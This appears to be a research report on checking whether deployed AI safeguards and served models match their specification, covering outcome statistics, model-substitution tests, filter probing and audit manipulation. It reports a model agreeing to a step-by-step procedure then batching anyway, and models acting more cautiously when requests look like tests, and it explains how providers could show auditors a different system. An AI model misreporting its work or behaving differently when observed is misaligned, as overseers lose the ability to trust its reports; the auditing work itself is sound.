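Behera and Payal's verifier is meant to predict harm from a record made before deployment. An evaluator of safeguards works in the other direction and tries to infer from the record of harm which configuration produced it. The proof also applies here because it never uses the order of events. It requires two possible worlds in which the evidence has the same distribution but the correct verdicts are opposite.

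Two versions of the invented service form such a pair. In the first world, the specified classifier runs on every request and 100 harmful attempts arrive each day. In the second, the routing fault is present and 34.5 harmful attempts arrive each day. Five harmful requests pass each day in both worlds, so if reporting is the same, the incident count has the same distribution over 90 days or over ten years. The verdict "match" is correct only in the first world. The bound of (1 − r)/2 therefore applies to any evaluator who uses only the incident record, however long it is.

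If an evaluator has good reason to think that attempts rarely fall by two-thirds, the faithful world is the more likely of the two. But that reason comes from outside the incident record, so the evaluator should state it as an assumption that others can challenge.

Behera and Payal also examined whether outcomes collected after the update could restore the missing distinction. Their monitor counts harm separately in each group of users and approves an update once there is enough statistical evidence that every group's harm rate is at or below 15%. It reached the right decision on all 272 pairs by 20,000 observations. They then tested it in 18 settings, varying how far the true rate was from the threshold, how rare the affected group was and how many outcomes were available to the monitor. It became reliable within 20,000 observations in only four settings, while another statistical method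 that also allows repeated checking did so in nine.

Those conditions are far easier than the ones in the invented service, where only 14.5 requests in a million are both harmful and successful even with the fault. The monitor also assumes that outcomes go missing for reasons unrelated to harm, which is doubtful when a fault disables the logging. Finally, it tests whether harm exceeds a threshold, not whether the safeguards match, so a service could pass with any classifier.

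*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues more broadly that outcomes alone typically can't identify the properties that matter for governance, and that better tooling won't solve this. That seems right for questions about the future or about what would have happened under another policy. But the argument is too pessimistic about configurations, because a server could have recorded which program handled a past request, even though incident reports don't contain that information.

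Real organisations also fail to keep the records that would separate the possibilities. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited a hiring service in Barcelona, using about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies. Overall outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, which hid a gap in mid-salary jobs, where the service shortlisted women at about 79% of the men's rate. The agency had no record of which profiles its search platform had excluded, and did not systematically collect what happened to candidates after shortlisting, so nobody could reconstruct some of the steps that led to the overall outcomes.

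### Records that fit a rule

Incident reports are limited evidence, so an evaluator might ask for a detailed log of actions instead. But someone can break a rule and still leave a log that is consistent with it. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, studied rules that allow people to use information only for a certain purpose. Their example is a physician who sends a patient's X-ray to his own private practice for analysis. Privacy law allows this if the purpose is treatment, but the physician also profits from the referral.

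The auditor works out everything a physician aiming only at treatment might do, then compares this with the log. Suppose the log shows that the X-ray alone was enough for a diagnosis and the physician sent it anyway. No plan aimed purely at treatment includes that step, so the auditor has found a violation. If the X-ray was not enough, sending it makes sense for treatment, but a physician who cared only about profit would have sent it too. The auditor can conclude only that the physician behaved as though he were obeying the rule. Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove compliance with a rule of this kind.

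They don't consider this much of a loss, because at worst the physician did the right thing for the wrong reason. That reassurance applies poorly to safeguards. The log they describe contains the actions that the rule governs, whereas an incident record contains only a small and uneven selection of what passed through the classifier. A different classifier that happened to give the same results last month may also respond differently to next month's requests.

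The result depends on how the rule is worded. An auditor can sometimes prove that a physician obeyed a rule against acting for profit, if the log contains an action that a profit-seeker would never have taken. A record could likewise establish that the deployed configuration matches the specified one if no other configuration could have produced that record, but an incident count could always have come from another configuration.

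*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) offers some experimental evidence that a finished product can fail to show how it was made. The study covers 2,031 sessions with eight language models. In one experiment, six models had to check fifty files one at a time. Under the default wording, none of the sixty sessions followed this procedure. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it all ten times, then read the files in a batch anyway. The shortcut was obvious in the log of the models' tool calls. When the instructions explicitly prohibited batch reading, four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time.

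Shin also asked ten people without special expertise to judge 29 matched pairs of sessions from the text alone, but excluded one from the main result who had information about the tool use. The majority of the remaining nine failed to recognise any of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Shin concludes that text cannot reliably reveal the difference. However, the test is small, and missing all 15 suggests that the raters were biased towards another answer, since random guessing would usually get a few right. Language models that judged the same text averaged 40% to 53% accuracy, while guessing among three options would give about 33%. The text evidently contained some information, though much less than the log.

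Shin's study is a single-author preprint about instructions from users, and it did not test deployed safeguards. It applies here because an evaluator who wants to know whether a step took place should look for a record of that step.

### What outcome data can do

Outcome data can disprove a match, sometimes with a single case. If the specification requires the service to reject every request from a banned account, one answered request from such an account disproves the match. This is harder when the specification allows some failures. The agreed wording for the invented classifier allows ten unscored requests in a million, so one harmful request without a score could fall within the limit. The evaluator can still examine the request involved in an incident, for instance by replaying it through the specified configuration.

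A high incident count does not by itself show that the safeguards differ from those specified. If they match, and there are 100 attempts a day and a reporting share of one in 1,000, the probability of four or more incidents in 90 days is about 0.12%. With ten times as many attempts, it rises to about 66%. Four or more incidents would therefore be strong evidence that at least one of these three assumptions is false, but the evaluator needs other evidence to decide which.

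Outcome data can also put an upper limit on harm, given stated assumptions. If the invented service has no incidents in 90 days, the 95% upper bound on the expected number of incidents is about 3.0. At one report per 1,000 passes, this allows up to 33 harmful requests to pass each day, more than twice as many as the routing fault lets through. The record does rule out a complete failure, because with the classifier switched off, 100 requests would pass each day and the chance of no incidents would be about one in 8,000. This conclusion depends on the assumed reporting rate. If only one pass in 10,000 were reported, the chance would be 41%.

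Incidents can also direct attention to particular safeguards. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) reports a survey of 52 public incidents involving language models and AI agents between March 2016 and January 2026. The researchers judged that a working layer around the model, such as a permission check or an output filter, would have fully prevented 40 of them (77%). That share can't be extended to all AI harm, since the survey contains only public incidents and the researchers judged for themselves which were preventable. But it gives an evaluator with limited time a reason to start with permissions and filters. Similarly, the attack on Hugging Face led experts, and then California's attorney general, to ask about OpenAI's safeguards.

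Records become more useful if operators log attempts as well as harm. In one test condition in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), the model Llama 3.1 attempted a prohibited action in 82% of cases but succeeded in only 41%, because guardrails outside the model stopped the rest. Counting only completed violations would have missed half of the attempts. If those guardrails failed in deployment, the rate of harm could double even if the model did not change.

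### Judging by outcomes instead

One objection is that regulators should judge results rather than configurations, because the public cares about harm and a classifier is only a means of preventing it. A rule about outcomes would not penalise an operator who replaces the specified classifier with a better one, and it would let companies find the cheapest safeguard that works. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that there is clearly no regulatory difficulty if an AI does what its user wanted and expected. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that an authority set an acceptable probability of failure, which statistical tests can check a system against without access to the model's internals.

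Checking outcomes works well for harms that are frequent and easy to see. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift an evaluator's odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. The calculation concerns test prompts, but it applies to any series of independent trials with known outcomes. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean trials shift the odds tenfold towards the lower one. A regulator who wants to know whether a customer-service chatbot often promises refunds it can't give could reasonably ignore its configuration and count the complaints.

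For rare harms, a clean record provides almost no evidence. Kaur finds that 520 clean trials multiply the odds of the riskier hypothesis by 0.77 when the harm rate is one in 1,000, where a factor of 1 would mean no evidence. At a rate of one in 100,000, the factor is about 0.997. Suppose one in a million harmful requests that pass the invented classifier leads to a catastrophe. The specified service would then cause one about every 550 years and the faulty service one about every 190 years. The chance of a clean record after a year is 99.8% for the specified service and 99.5% for the faulty one. A regulator who waits for outcomes would therefore learn almost nothing before a catastrophe, and even one catastrophe would raise the odds of a fault less than threefold.

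Changes in the number of attempts cause a different problem, which affects common harms too. The faulty service with 34.5 attempts a day and the faithful service with 100 both let 5 through, so a regulator that looks only at outcomes would treat them alike. If attempts on the faulty service then rise to 100, 14.5 will pass, and if attackers discover the unprotected route, all 100 could. Outcomes under light attack are therefore a poor guide to outcomes under heavy attack. People can also manipulate outcomes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which considers when countries might relax restrictions on AI development, treats an absence of incidents as weak evidence that relaxing the restrictions is safe. It warns that anyone opposed to relaxing them could cause incidents on purpose.

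Reed and colleagues conclude that retrospective supervision becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI, and they want regulation to become active instead of reactive. They worry mainly that such systems act unpredictably and that knowledge of the risks is spread across the supply chain, but these concerns lead to the same doubt about waiting for results.

Test results apply to the public only if users get the tested configuration or an equivalent one. An outcome standard that relies on testing therefore still requires checking whether the deployed safeguards match those specified, which the standard was supposed to make unnecessary. This is the main weakness in the strongest argument for outcome standards, which is that regulators can run as many tests as they like instead of waiting for records to accumulate. Levy and Perl propose something close to this, but their method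 measures failures that arise within the system and does not cover deliberate attacks, which safeguards against misuse have to withstand.

In aviation, which Levy and Perl take as their model, flight control must fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation. An airline would need about three billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years for a single aircraft, to demonstrate this from outcomes alone with 95% confidence. Aviation authorities combine this target with a standard that requires a fully traceable software development process.

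## Testing the deployed system from outside

An evaluator with black-box access can send requests to the deployed system and compare its responses with those of the specified configuration. Researchers developed most published methods for customers who suspect that a provider charges for one model and serves a cheaper one. These methods test which model is answering, so an evaluator of safeguards also has to probe the filters around the model separately.

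### From a reference to a decision

The evaluator first needs reference responses from the specified model. If the developer has published the model's weights, the evaluator can run the model on a separate computer. If the model is closed, the developer has to provide the reference, for instance through access to the version that evaluators tested before release. The evaluator can also use responses saved earlier from the same service, but these show only whether the service has changed since then.

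The evaluator then chooses prompts and sends each one to both systems, often several times because a model's answers vary. The evaluator uses the responses to compute a statistic, a number that tends to be larger the more the two systems' responses differ. If the statistic exceeds a threshold, chosen so that identical systems would rarely produce a larger value, the evaluator concludes that the systems differ.

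Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave this procedure its standard form for language models. Let π(x) be the chance of choosing prompt x, P(y | x) the chance that the reference gives response y to it, and Q(y | x) the same chance for the deployed system. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to refute, is that for every prompt and response

π(x)P(y | x) = π(x)Q(y | x)

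The null hypothesis is that the response distributions are equal, with a margin of zero, on the chosen prompts. Rejecting it shows that the responses differ but not why. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) instead defines the null hypothesis as unchanged model parameters, yet its list of possible changes includes a new system prompt. A new system prompt changes the responses but not the parameters, so an evaluator of safeguards should use the hypothesis about responses.

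### A distance between two sets of responses

Gao and colleagues' statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two distributions are. It relies on a kernel k, a function that scores how alike two responses are. If z and z′ are responses from the reference, and w and w′ are responses from the deployed system, all to the same prompt, then

MMD = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2E[k(z, w)]

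where E means the average over random draws. The first two terms measure how alike the responses are within each system, and the last measures how alike they are across the two. If the systems are the same, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero.

The simplest kernel equals 1 if two responses are identical and 0 otherwise. *AgentProv* (2026), a method that tests which tools an AI agent chooses, uses such a kernel. The MMD then reduces to the squared distance between two lists of frequencies. Suppose a prompt asks for a choice between tea and coffee. The reference chooses tea nine times out of ten, and the deployed system three times out of ten. The squared distance is (0.9 − 0.3)² + (0.1 − 0.7)² = 0.72.

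The evaluator can use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain a distance of 0.72. If the systems are the same, it makes no difference which system gave which answer. The evaluator pools the 20 answers, 12 of which are tea. They then split the answers at random into two groups of ten and recompute the distance. Of the 184,756 possible splits, 3,652 give a distance of 0.72 or more. The p-value is the share of such splits, about 2%, so at the usual 5% level the evaluator would conclude that the systems differ.

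Longer responses almost never repeat word for word, so the identical-or-not kernel is useless in small samples. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer a kernel that counts the positions at which two responses have the same token (a word or part of a word). This kernel works well in practice but can miss real differences. Suppose one system answers "yes yes" or "no no", and another answers "yes no" or "no yes", each with equal chance. Both systems have "yes" at each position half the time, so the MMD is zero even though they never give the same answer.

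In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked versions of a model. Compression, also called quantisation, stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save computing power. The test's power varied widely. It detected 8-bit compression of Llama-3 8B, one of Meta's open models, 79% of the time, but detected compression of its successor, Llama-3.1 8B, only 8% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

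Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave responses that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Responses from one Perplexity endpoint differed from those of the published Llama-3 8B about as much as responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, did. These differences don't prove that a company swapped models, since wrong settings could also cause them. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

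### When only some requests go to another model

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) tested several detection methods on harder cases. Text classifiers trying to tell a model's output from that of its compressed version were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Statistical tests also lost power when a provider substituted another model on only some requests.

Much of that loss follows from the formula for the MMD. If a share ρ of requests goes to a substitute, the deployed distribution is a mixture, and its MMD from the reference is ρ² times that of the substitute alone. In the tea example, sending 10% of requests to the substitute lowers the share of tea from 90% to 84%, and the MMD is 0.0072, compared with 0.72 when every request goes to the substitute.

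A routing fault also affects only some requests, so this weakness matters even if nobody is cheating. Anthropic's routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests. At that rate, the MMD would be 0.000064 times as large as if every request had gone to the wrong servers.

### Why honest services differ from one another

A test that compares a provider with a single reference may also detect real differences that were not caused by substituting another model, because honest providers run the same model in different ways. They choose different temperatures (a setting that controls how random word choice is), discourage repetition to varying degrees and often add their own system prompts.

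The evaluator can instead test the composite null hypothesis that the responses come from one of a set of legitimate configurations. Gao and colleagues used a small version of this test, flagging an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and a common half-precision format.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests against a much larger set. Its method assumes that changing the settings makes all responses slightly more or less typical of the model, while partial substitution adds a few very untypical ones. It first corrects for the general shift, then counts the very untypical responses that remain.

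The evaluator sends each prompt once, then has a local copy of the claimed model read the responses and report how probable it considered every token. A token's surprisal is −log of that probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. Subtracting the surprisal that the model would expect on average gives the excess surprisal. The method adds this up over the response and divides by its standard deviation:

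z(T) = Σ(surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(Σ variance)

Suppose that at each of 30 positions the model would produce a common word with probability 90% and a rare one with probability 10%. On average, it would produce three rare words. A response with nine rare words scores about 3.7, and one with three scores zero.

These scores depend on the temperature T, which the evaluator doesn't know. The evaluator therefore tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero. This step, called temperature alignment, removes most of the general shift. The evaluator then counts the responses that still score above 3.

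To set the threshold, the evaluator generates responses with the claimed model under each of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulates many honest audits. For each configuration, the evaluator finds a count of untypical responses that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time. The threshold is the largest of these counts. In audits of 200 requests, the thresholds ranged from five to eight.

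Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 honest endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate on any endpoint was 0.069. They also simulated partial substitution by mixing in real responses from other models. The table gives the method's power to detect this when 10% of 200 requests went to the substitute.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Responses up to 30 tokens | Responses up to 400 tokens |
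|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

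Power is at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. The other three all involve the previous release of the claimed model, and power is zero in one of them. With 400 requests and 25% substitution, the method caught the old release on its developer's platform 98% of the time from short responses but only 7% of the time from long ones. The long responses were also generated with each provider's default settings, so length alone may not explain the differences between the columns. Long responses from the same release were much easier to detect when another company served it, so power depends on both the substitute model and how the provider runs it.

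Two older tests had no power under the same composite null, at 10% substitution and 200 requests. One was Gao and colleagues' test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposed the other, which ranks each response among reference responses to the same prompt and checks whether the ranks are evenly spread. Mei and colleagues had to adapt both tests, and developers of a new method have little reason to optimize competing tests. However, Mei and colleagues also tried a version of Gao and colleagues' test closer to its original design, with ten responses per prompt, and its power was again zero against both substitutes.

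An independent experiment points to the same trade-off. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran Gao and colleagues' test on honest services with varying system prompts and temperatures, without widening the null hypothesis. The test caught all 60 substitutions but raised false alarms in 29 of 30 honest trials. In these experiments, the test was never both sensitive to substitutions and tolerant of honest variation.

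An evaluator of safeguards should count a configuration as legitimate only if the specification allows it. Mei and colleagues' set of legitimate configurations may be too broad for this purpose, because it includes compressed weights and a default system prompt, which a specification might exclude. One provider adds its own system prompt, and their method flagged it in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% of audits with long ones. Those flags would be false alarms in a test of model identity, but useful findings if the specification names a different system prompt.

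The method also needs the weights of the claimed model. A customer can audit a provider of Qwen this way for less than $0.16 in request charges, but cannot do the same for a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra unless the developer cooperates.

### Fingerprints from facts and probabilities

Fang and colleagues fingerprint closed models by asking them about obscure facts. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, and no model answers very obscure questions consistently. The method uses questions in between, to which a model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models answer differently. In tests on four models, each repeated its own earlier answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

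The evaluator collects these questions through the developer's official service and asks them again to measure how often the model disagrees with itself. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.3% on 224 questions (about three disagreements), with a 99% upper confidence bound of about 4.4%. The evaluator then asks the suspect service the same questions and flags it if there are too many disagreements for a true rate of 4.4% to explain.

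The method detected all 155 substitutions that Fang and colleagues considered economically relevant among 16 models, with no false alarms in 16 honest trials. Partial substitution was again harder to detect. With two rounds of questions, the method had a 95% chance of detecting it only when at least 15% to 34% of requests went to a cheap substitute, or 22% to 55% to one of the same class. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 after the questions had been prepared.

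Passing this test is weak evidence of a match. One platform disagreed with the Sonnet reference on 5.4% of questions, four times the reference's own disagreement rate, and still passed. The 155 substitutions also only swapped one separately listed model for another. A model retrained to remove its refusals might keep most of its factual knowledge, including its characteristic errors, so matching answers wouldn't show that the trained refusals are intact.

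Token probabilities are more sensitive to small changes, when a service reveals them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate a little between identical requests, so the evaluator repeats the request and averages them. If ā₁ᵢ and ā₂ᵢ are the averages for token i at two different times, and n tokens appear in total, the statistic is

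S = (1/n) Σ |ā₁ᵢ − ā₂ᵢ|

A permutation test then gives the p-value. In experiments on small open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning (further training on new examples). Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They had no independent record of when the providers changed something, so the number of false alarms among the 37 is unknown. Of the providers they contacted, two declined to share details and two didn't reply.

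The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or a new system prompt. It works best as an inexpensive way to decide when to repeat slower tests, including tests of the safeguards. It would also miss changes to access routes that the evaluator isn't monitoring. On three occasions in 2025, Grok users on X got a modified system prompt, which someone monitoring only xAI's API might not have noticed.

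A cooperating developer can make its model easier to recognise. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) have an auditor prepare a secret list of words for each model before deployment. Some services display a summary of the model's reasoning beside the answer, and a small add-on makes the model use the listed words more often in that summary. The auditor can later count these words to check whether the summary fits the claimed model. However, if the provider generates summaries and answers separately, a genuine summary could accompany an answer from another model.

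### Probing a filter on every route

None of these tests of model identity would detect the fault in the invented service, because the specified model answers every request there and the classifier never blocks a harmless one. Questions about obscure facts or the letter "x" would get the same responses with or without the fault, however many the evaluator sent.

To test the classifier, the evaluator needs probes that the classifier should block, drawn from the same kinds of request as the test set behind the 95% claim. The evaluator sends the same probes through every route (the app, the API and each cloud reseller) and from every type of account that the specification covers. Because the probes are the same, a difference in results between two routes can't be due to easier requests on one of them.

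Fang and colleagues offer a reason to test across account types. Seven of the platforms they audited sold Claude Opus 4.6 at a low and a higher price. Their test flagged the cheaper version on five of these platforms and the more expensive version on one. The test measured model identity, not filters, but an evaluator who had bought only the expensive version would have missed most of the discrepancies.

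Each probe should start a new conversation, because sticky routing keeps a conversation on the same route. The evaluator should also test the routes in random order over the same hours, because operators change how they distribute traffic. Every harmful probe needs a harmless counterpart on the same subject. Otherwise, a route that was down or blocked every request would appear to have a perfect filter.

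The number of probes depends on the two rates that the evaluator wants to tell apart. With p₀ = 5% for the specified pass rate and p₁ = 14.5% for the rate under the routing fault, the normal approximation gives

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]² ≈ 48

Here 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5% and 0.842 to a power of 80%. About 50 probes are therefore enough. An exact calculation gives 53, where the route is flagged if six or more get through.

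This calculation covers a single combination of route and account type. Three routes and four account types give 12 combinations, and if each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm on a service that matches its specification is about 46%. Dividing the 5% among the 12 tests keeps the overall chance to at most 5%, but it raises the number of probes needed to about 84 per combination, or roughly 1,000 in total.

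Comparing two routes directly takes more probes because both rates are uncertain. Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 14.5% rate takes about 120 probes on each route if the two sets of probes are unrelated. If the evaluator sends identical probes on both routes and the classifier always gives the same result for the same text, about 70 pairs are enough, since any probe that gets through on only one route must have bypassed the classifier on that route. This comparison won't reveal a fault that both routes share.

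Larger faults take far fewer probes to detect. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, for instance, the bioweapons classifiers blocked nothing. If three probes in a row got through, an evaluator could have been fairly confident of a fault, because a classifier that blocks 95% of harmful requests would miss all three about once in 8,000 tries. However, the evaluator would have had difficulty getting a contractor's account to send the probes from.

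An evaluator can't always tell what stopped a probe. Some services mark a blocked request with an error code, but on others a block by the classifier looks like a refusal by the model, so the evaluator measures all the safeguards together. Suppose the model in the invented service refuses 80% of the harmful requests that get past the classifier. Then 1% of harmful requests get an answer as specified and 2.9% with the fault, and by the same approximation it takes about 260 probes to tell these rates apart. The model's trained refusals protect users, but they also make the missing classifier harder to notice.

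An operator can make it easier to check whether a classifier scores every request by agreeing on a harmless test phrase that the classifier must always block. Antivirus companies use a standard harmless file in the same way. If 10% of requests miss the classifier, sending the phrase 29 times gives a 95% chance that at least one gets through. If 0.8% miss it, the same chance requires 373 requests. The agreed wording for the invented classifier allows ten unscored requests in a million, so even one unblocked phrase among a few hundred would be strong evidence of a fault. The test doesn't measure how well the classifier recognises real harmful requests. The operator can also easily recognise the phrase, which matters if it treats evaluators differently from other users.

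### When a test finds no difference

Suppose an evaluator sends the same 20 harmful probes through the specified configuration and the deployed one. One gets through the first and three get through the second. A standard test, which treats the two sets as separate samples, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.30, which is not significant. But the observed rates of 5% and 15% are almost exactly what the routing fault would produce, and the test used too few probes to detect it.

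Failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't prove that it is true. If a report treats "no significant difference" as a match, an operator who pays for the test would have a reason to keep the sample small, because a small sample is less likely to reveal a difference.

An equivalence test takes as its null hypothesis that the two block rates differ by at least a stated margin, and the evaluator must reject this hypothesis before concluding that the rates are equivalent. The evaluator runs two one-sided tests to rule out that the deployed rate is too low or too high. Equivalently, the evaluator computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declares equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

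Suppose both configurations really block 95% of harmful requests and the margin is two percentage points. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of probes needed on each side is

n = 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.02² ≈ 2,030

The evaluator therefore needs about 2,000 probes per side, some forty times as many as the test for the routing fault. With that many, the evaluator can declare equivalence only if the observed block rates differ by at most about 0.9 percentage points. Halving the equivalence margin would quadruple the number of probes.

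The evaluator can use fewer probes by asking a narrower question. If it matters only that the deployed filter isn't worse, one of the two tests is enough and takes about 1,470 probes a side. If the specification gives 95% as a fixed figure for a named test set, the evaluator can test the deployed system alone with about 1,000 probes. The evaluator needs more probes if the deployed filter is slightly worse but still acceptable. At a true block rate of 94%, halfway to the edge of the margin, showing that the filter is within the margin takes about 6,400 probes a side.

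A deployed system can pass an equivalence test without matching its specified configuration. If 0.8% of harmful requests miss the classifier, the block rate falls from 95% to 94.24%, well within a two-percentage-point margin. The service passes despite violating the promise to run the classifier on every request. The result also applies only to the kinds of harmful requests in the probe set.

Equivalence is harder to define for tests of model identity. Gao and colleagues estimate the distance between models as well as testing whether it is zero, so an evaluator could require an upper confidence bound on the MMD to be below some margin. But a small MMD under their kernel doesn't guarantee similar responses, as the "yes yes" example shows, and nobody has established which distance would matter for safety.

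### Safeguards that probes cannot reach

A probe tests only what affects the response. Several of the layers that developers describe act later, or on people other than the evaluator.

| Safeguard | What a probe may reveal | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Later account review | Whether the operator restricts the evaluator's account | Whether anyone reviewed an account that stays open |
| Monitoring that records without blocking | Nothing, because the response is the same | Whether the monitor ran and whether staff read its alerts |
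| Vetting for wider permissions | What an approved account can do | How carefully staff check applicants |
| Monitoring of the developer's own staff and agents | Nothing, because customers have no access | Whether it covers all internal use |
| Protection of the model's weights | Nothing | Whether the controls would stop a theft |

Account review can also distort the other tests. After enough harmful probes, the operator may restrict the evaluator's account, and later blocks will depend on the account's history as well as the classifier. The evaluator should record when this happens and analyse the later probes separately.

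If the account stays open after 50 harmful probes, the review system may be broken, its threshold may be higher than 50, or a staff member may have looked at the account and recognised that it belonged to an evaluator. The responses are the same in all three cases, so the evaluator would need the operator's review records to tell which applies.

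## When the evaluator may be shown a different system

The tests described so far rely on the deployed system treating an evaluator's probe the same way it would treat an identical request from a user. If it doesn't, the results of even a correctly run test apply only to the interface the evaluator used.

Suppose the operator of the invented service gives evaluators their own connection to servers where the classifier works. The routing fault still sends 10% of users' requests past the classifier, but it never affects a probe. The test with 100 probes now flags the service 2.8% of the time, as often as it would flag a faithful one. Sending more probes would not reveal the fault and would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong rate. With 10,000 probes, the estimate would fall within about 0.4 percentage points of 5%, while 14.5% of users' harmful requests would still get through.

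### Accidental and deliberate differences

An operator can accidentally show evaluators a different system from the one users get. Some accounts have exemptions, as under OpenAI's Trusted Access programme, and an evaluator who tests from one may wrongly report that ordinary users lack protection. A staging version, the copy on which engineers try out changes before release, may contain a classifier that users don't have yet. An operator may also update its main service but forget to update the copy that evaluators use, so they test an old configuration. These mistakes can make the deployed safeguards look better or worse than they are. Even when the configurations are identical, evaluators and users can get different answers if the model behaves more cautiously when a request reads like a test.

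Researchers who study social media have met this problem repeatedly. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023, since rewritten), Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues cite discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues mention that Meta gave scientists inconsistent data, and that critics found Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study of polarisation. Such discrepancies undermine the research whether or not anyone meant to mislead, though they don't establish that anyone did.

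Another case at Meta looks deliberate. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters report on the Meta Ad Library, a search tool for advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what it found. The regulators' search results were accurate, because those advertisements were gone, but the regulators could no longer infer from the results how many scams remained elsewhere.

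### Volkswagen's laboratory and road results

The best-known deliberate case involves Volkswagen's diesel cars, which passed the laboratory test that American regulators use to certify diesel cars. In the test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. According to their May 2014 report, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

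In a notice of violation in September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency explained why the Volkswagens' emissions differed between the laboratory and the road. The cars' software used signals such as speed and steering wheel position to recognise the laboratory test, and ran the emission controls fully only during it. The notice covered nearly half a million cars.

Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the software, which detected the test every time. The software did not treat road driving as a test, so measurements taken on the road could show that the laboratory figures did not describe real driving, but not why. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It admitted what the software did only after regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation. An evaluator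 of safeguards has a slightly easier task, because a mismatch is a finding whether or not anyone intended it.

### What a single interface cannot reveal

Most of the theory on this problem concerns fairness audits. An auditor might check, for example, whether a lending system approves men and women at similar rates. Researchers call it fairwashing when a provider makes an unfair system look fair to the auditor.

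Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that an auditor with only one audit interface cannot detect any manipulation that meets the audited threshold. They assume that the provider recognises the auditor's queries and knows what the auditor will calculate from the answers. If the honest answers meet the threshold, the provider sends them. If they don't, the provider looks for a set of answers that does and sends that instead, and the auditor, who has nothing to compare the answers with, passes the system. If no such set exists, every provider would fail, so the audit cannot distinguish a fair system from an unfair one.

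This argument doesn't depend on fairness, so it also applies to safeguards. The task is easier here because the provider doesn't have to compose answers. It can run the specified configuration for evaluators and a cheaper one for everyone else. An evaluator would get the same responses from a provider that runs the specified configuration for everyone. Behera and Payal's bound for outcome records therefore also applies, and an evaluator who never abstains must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

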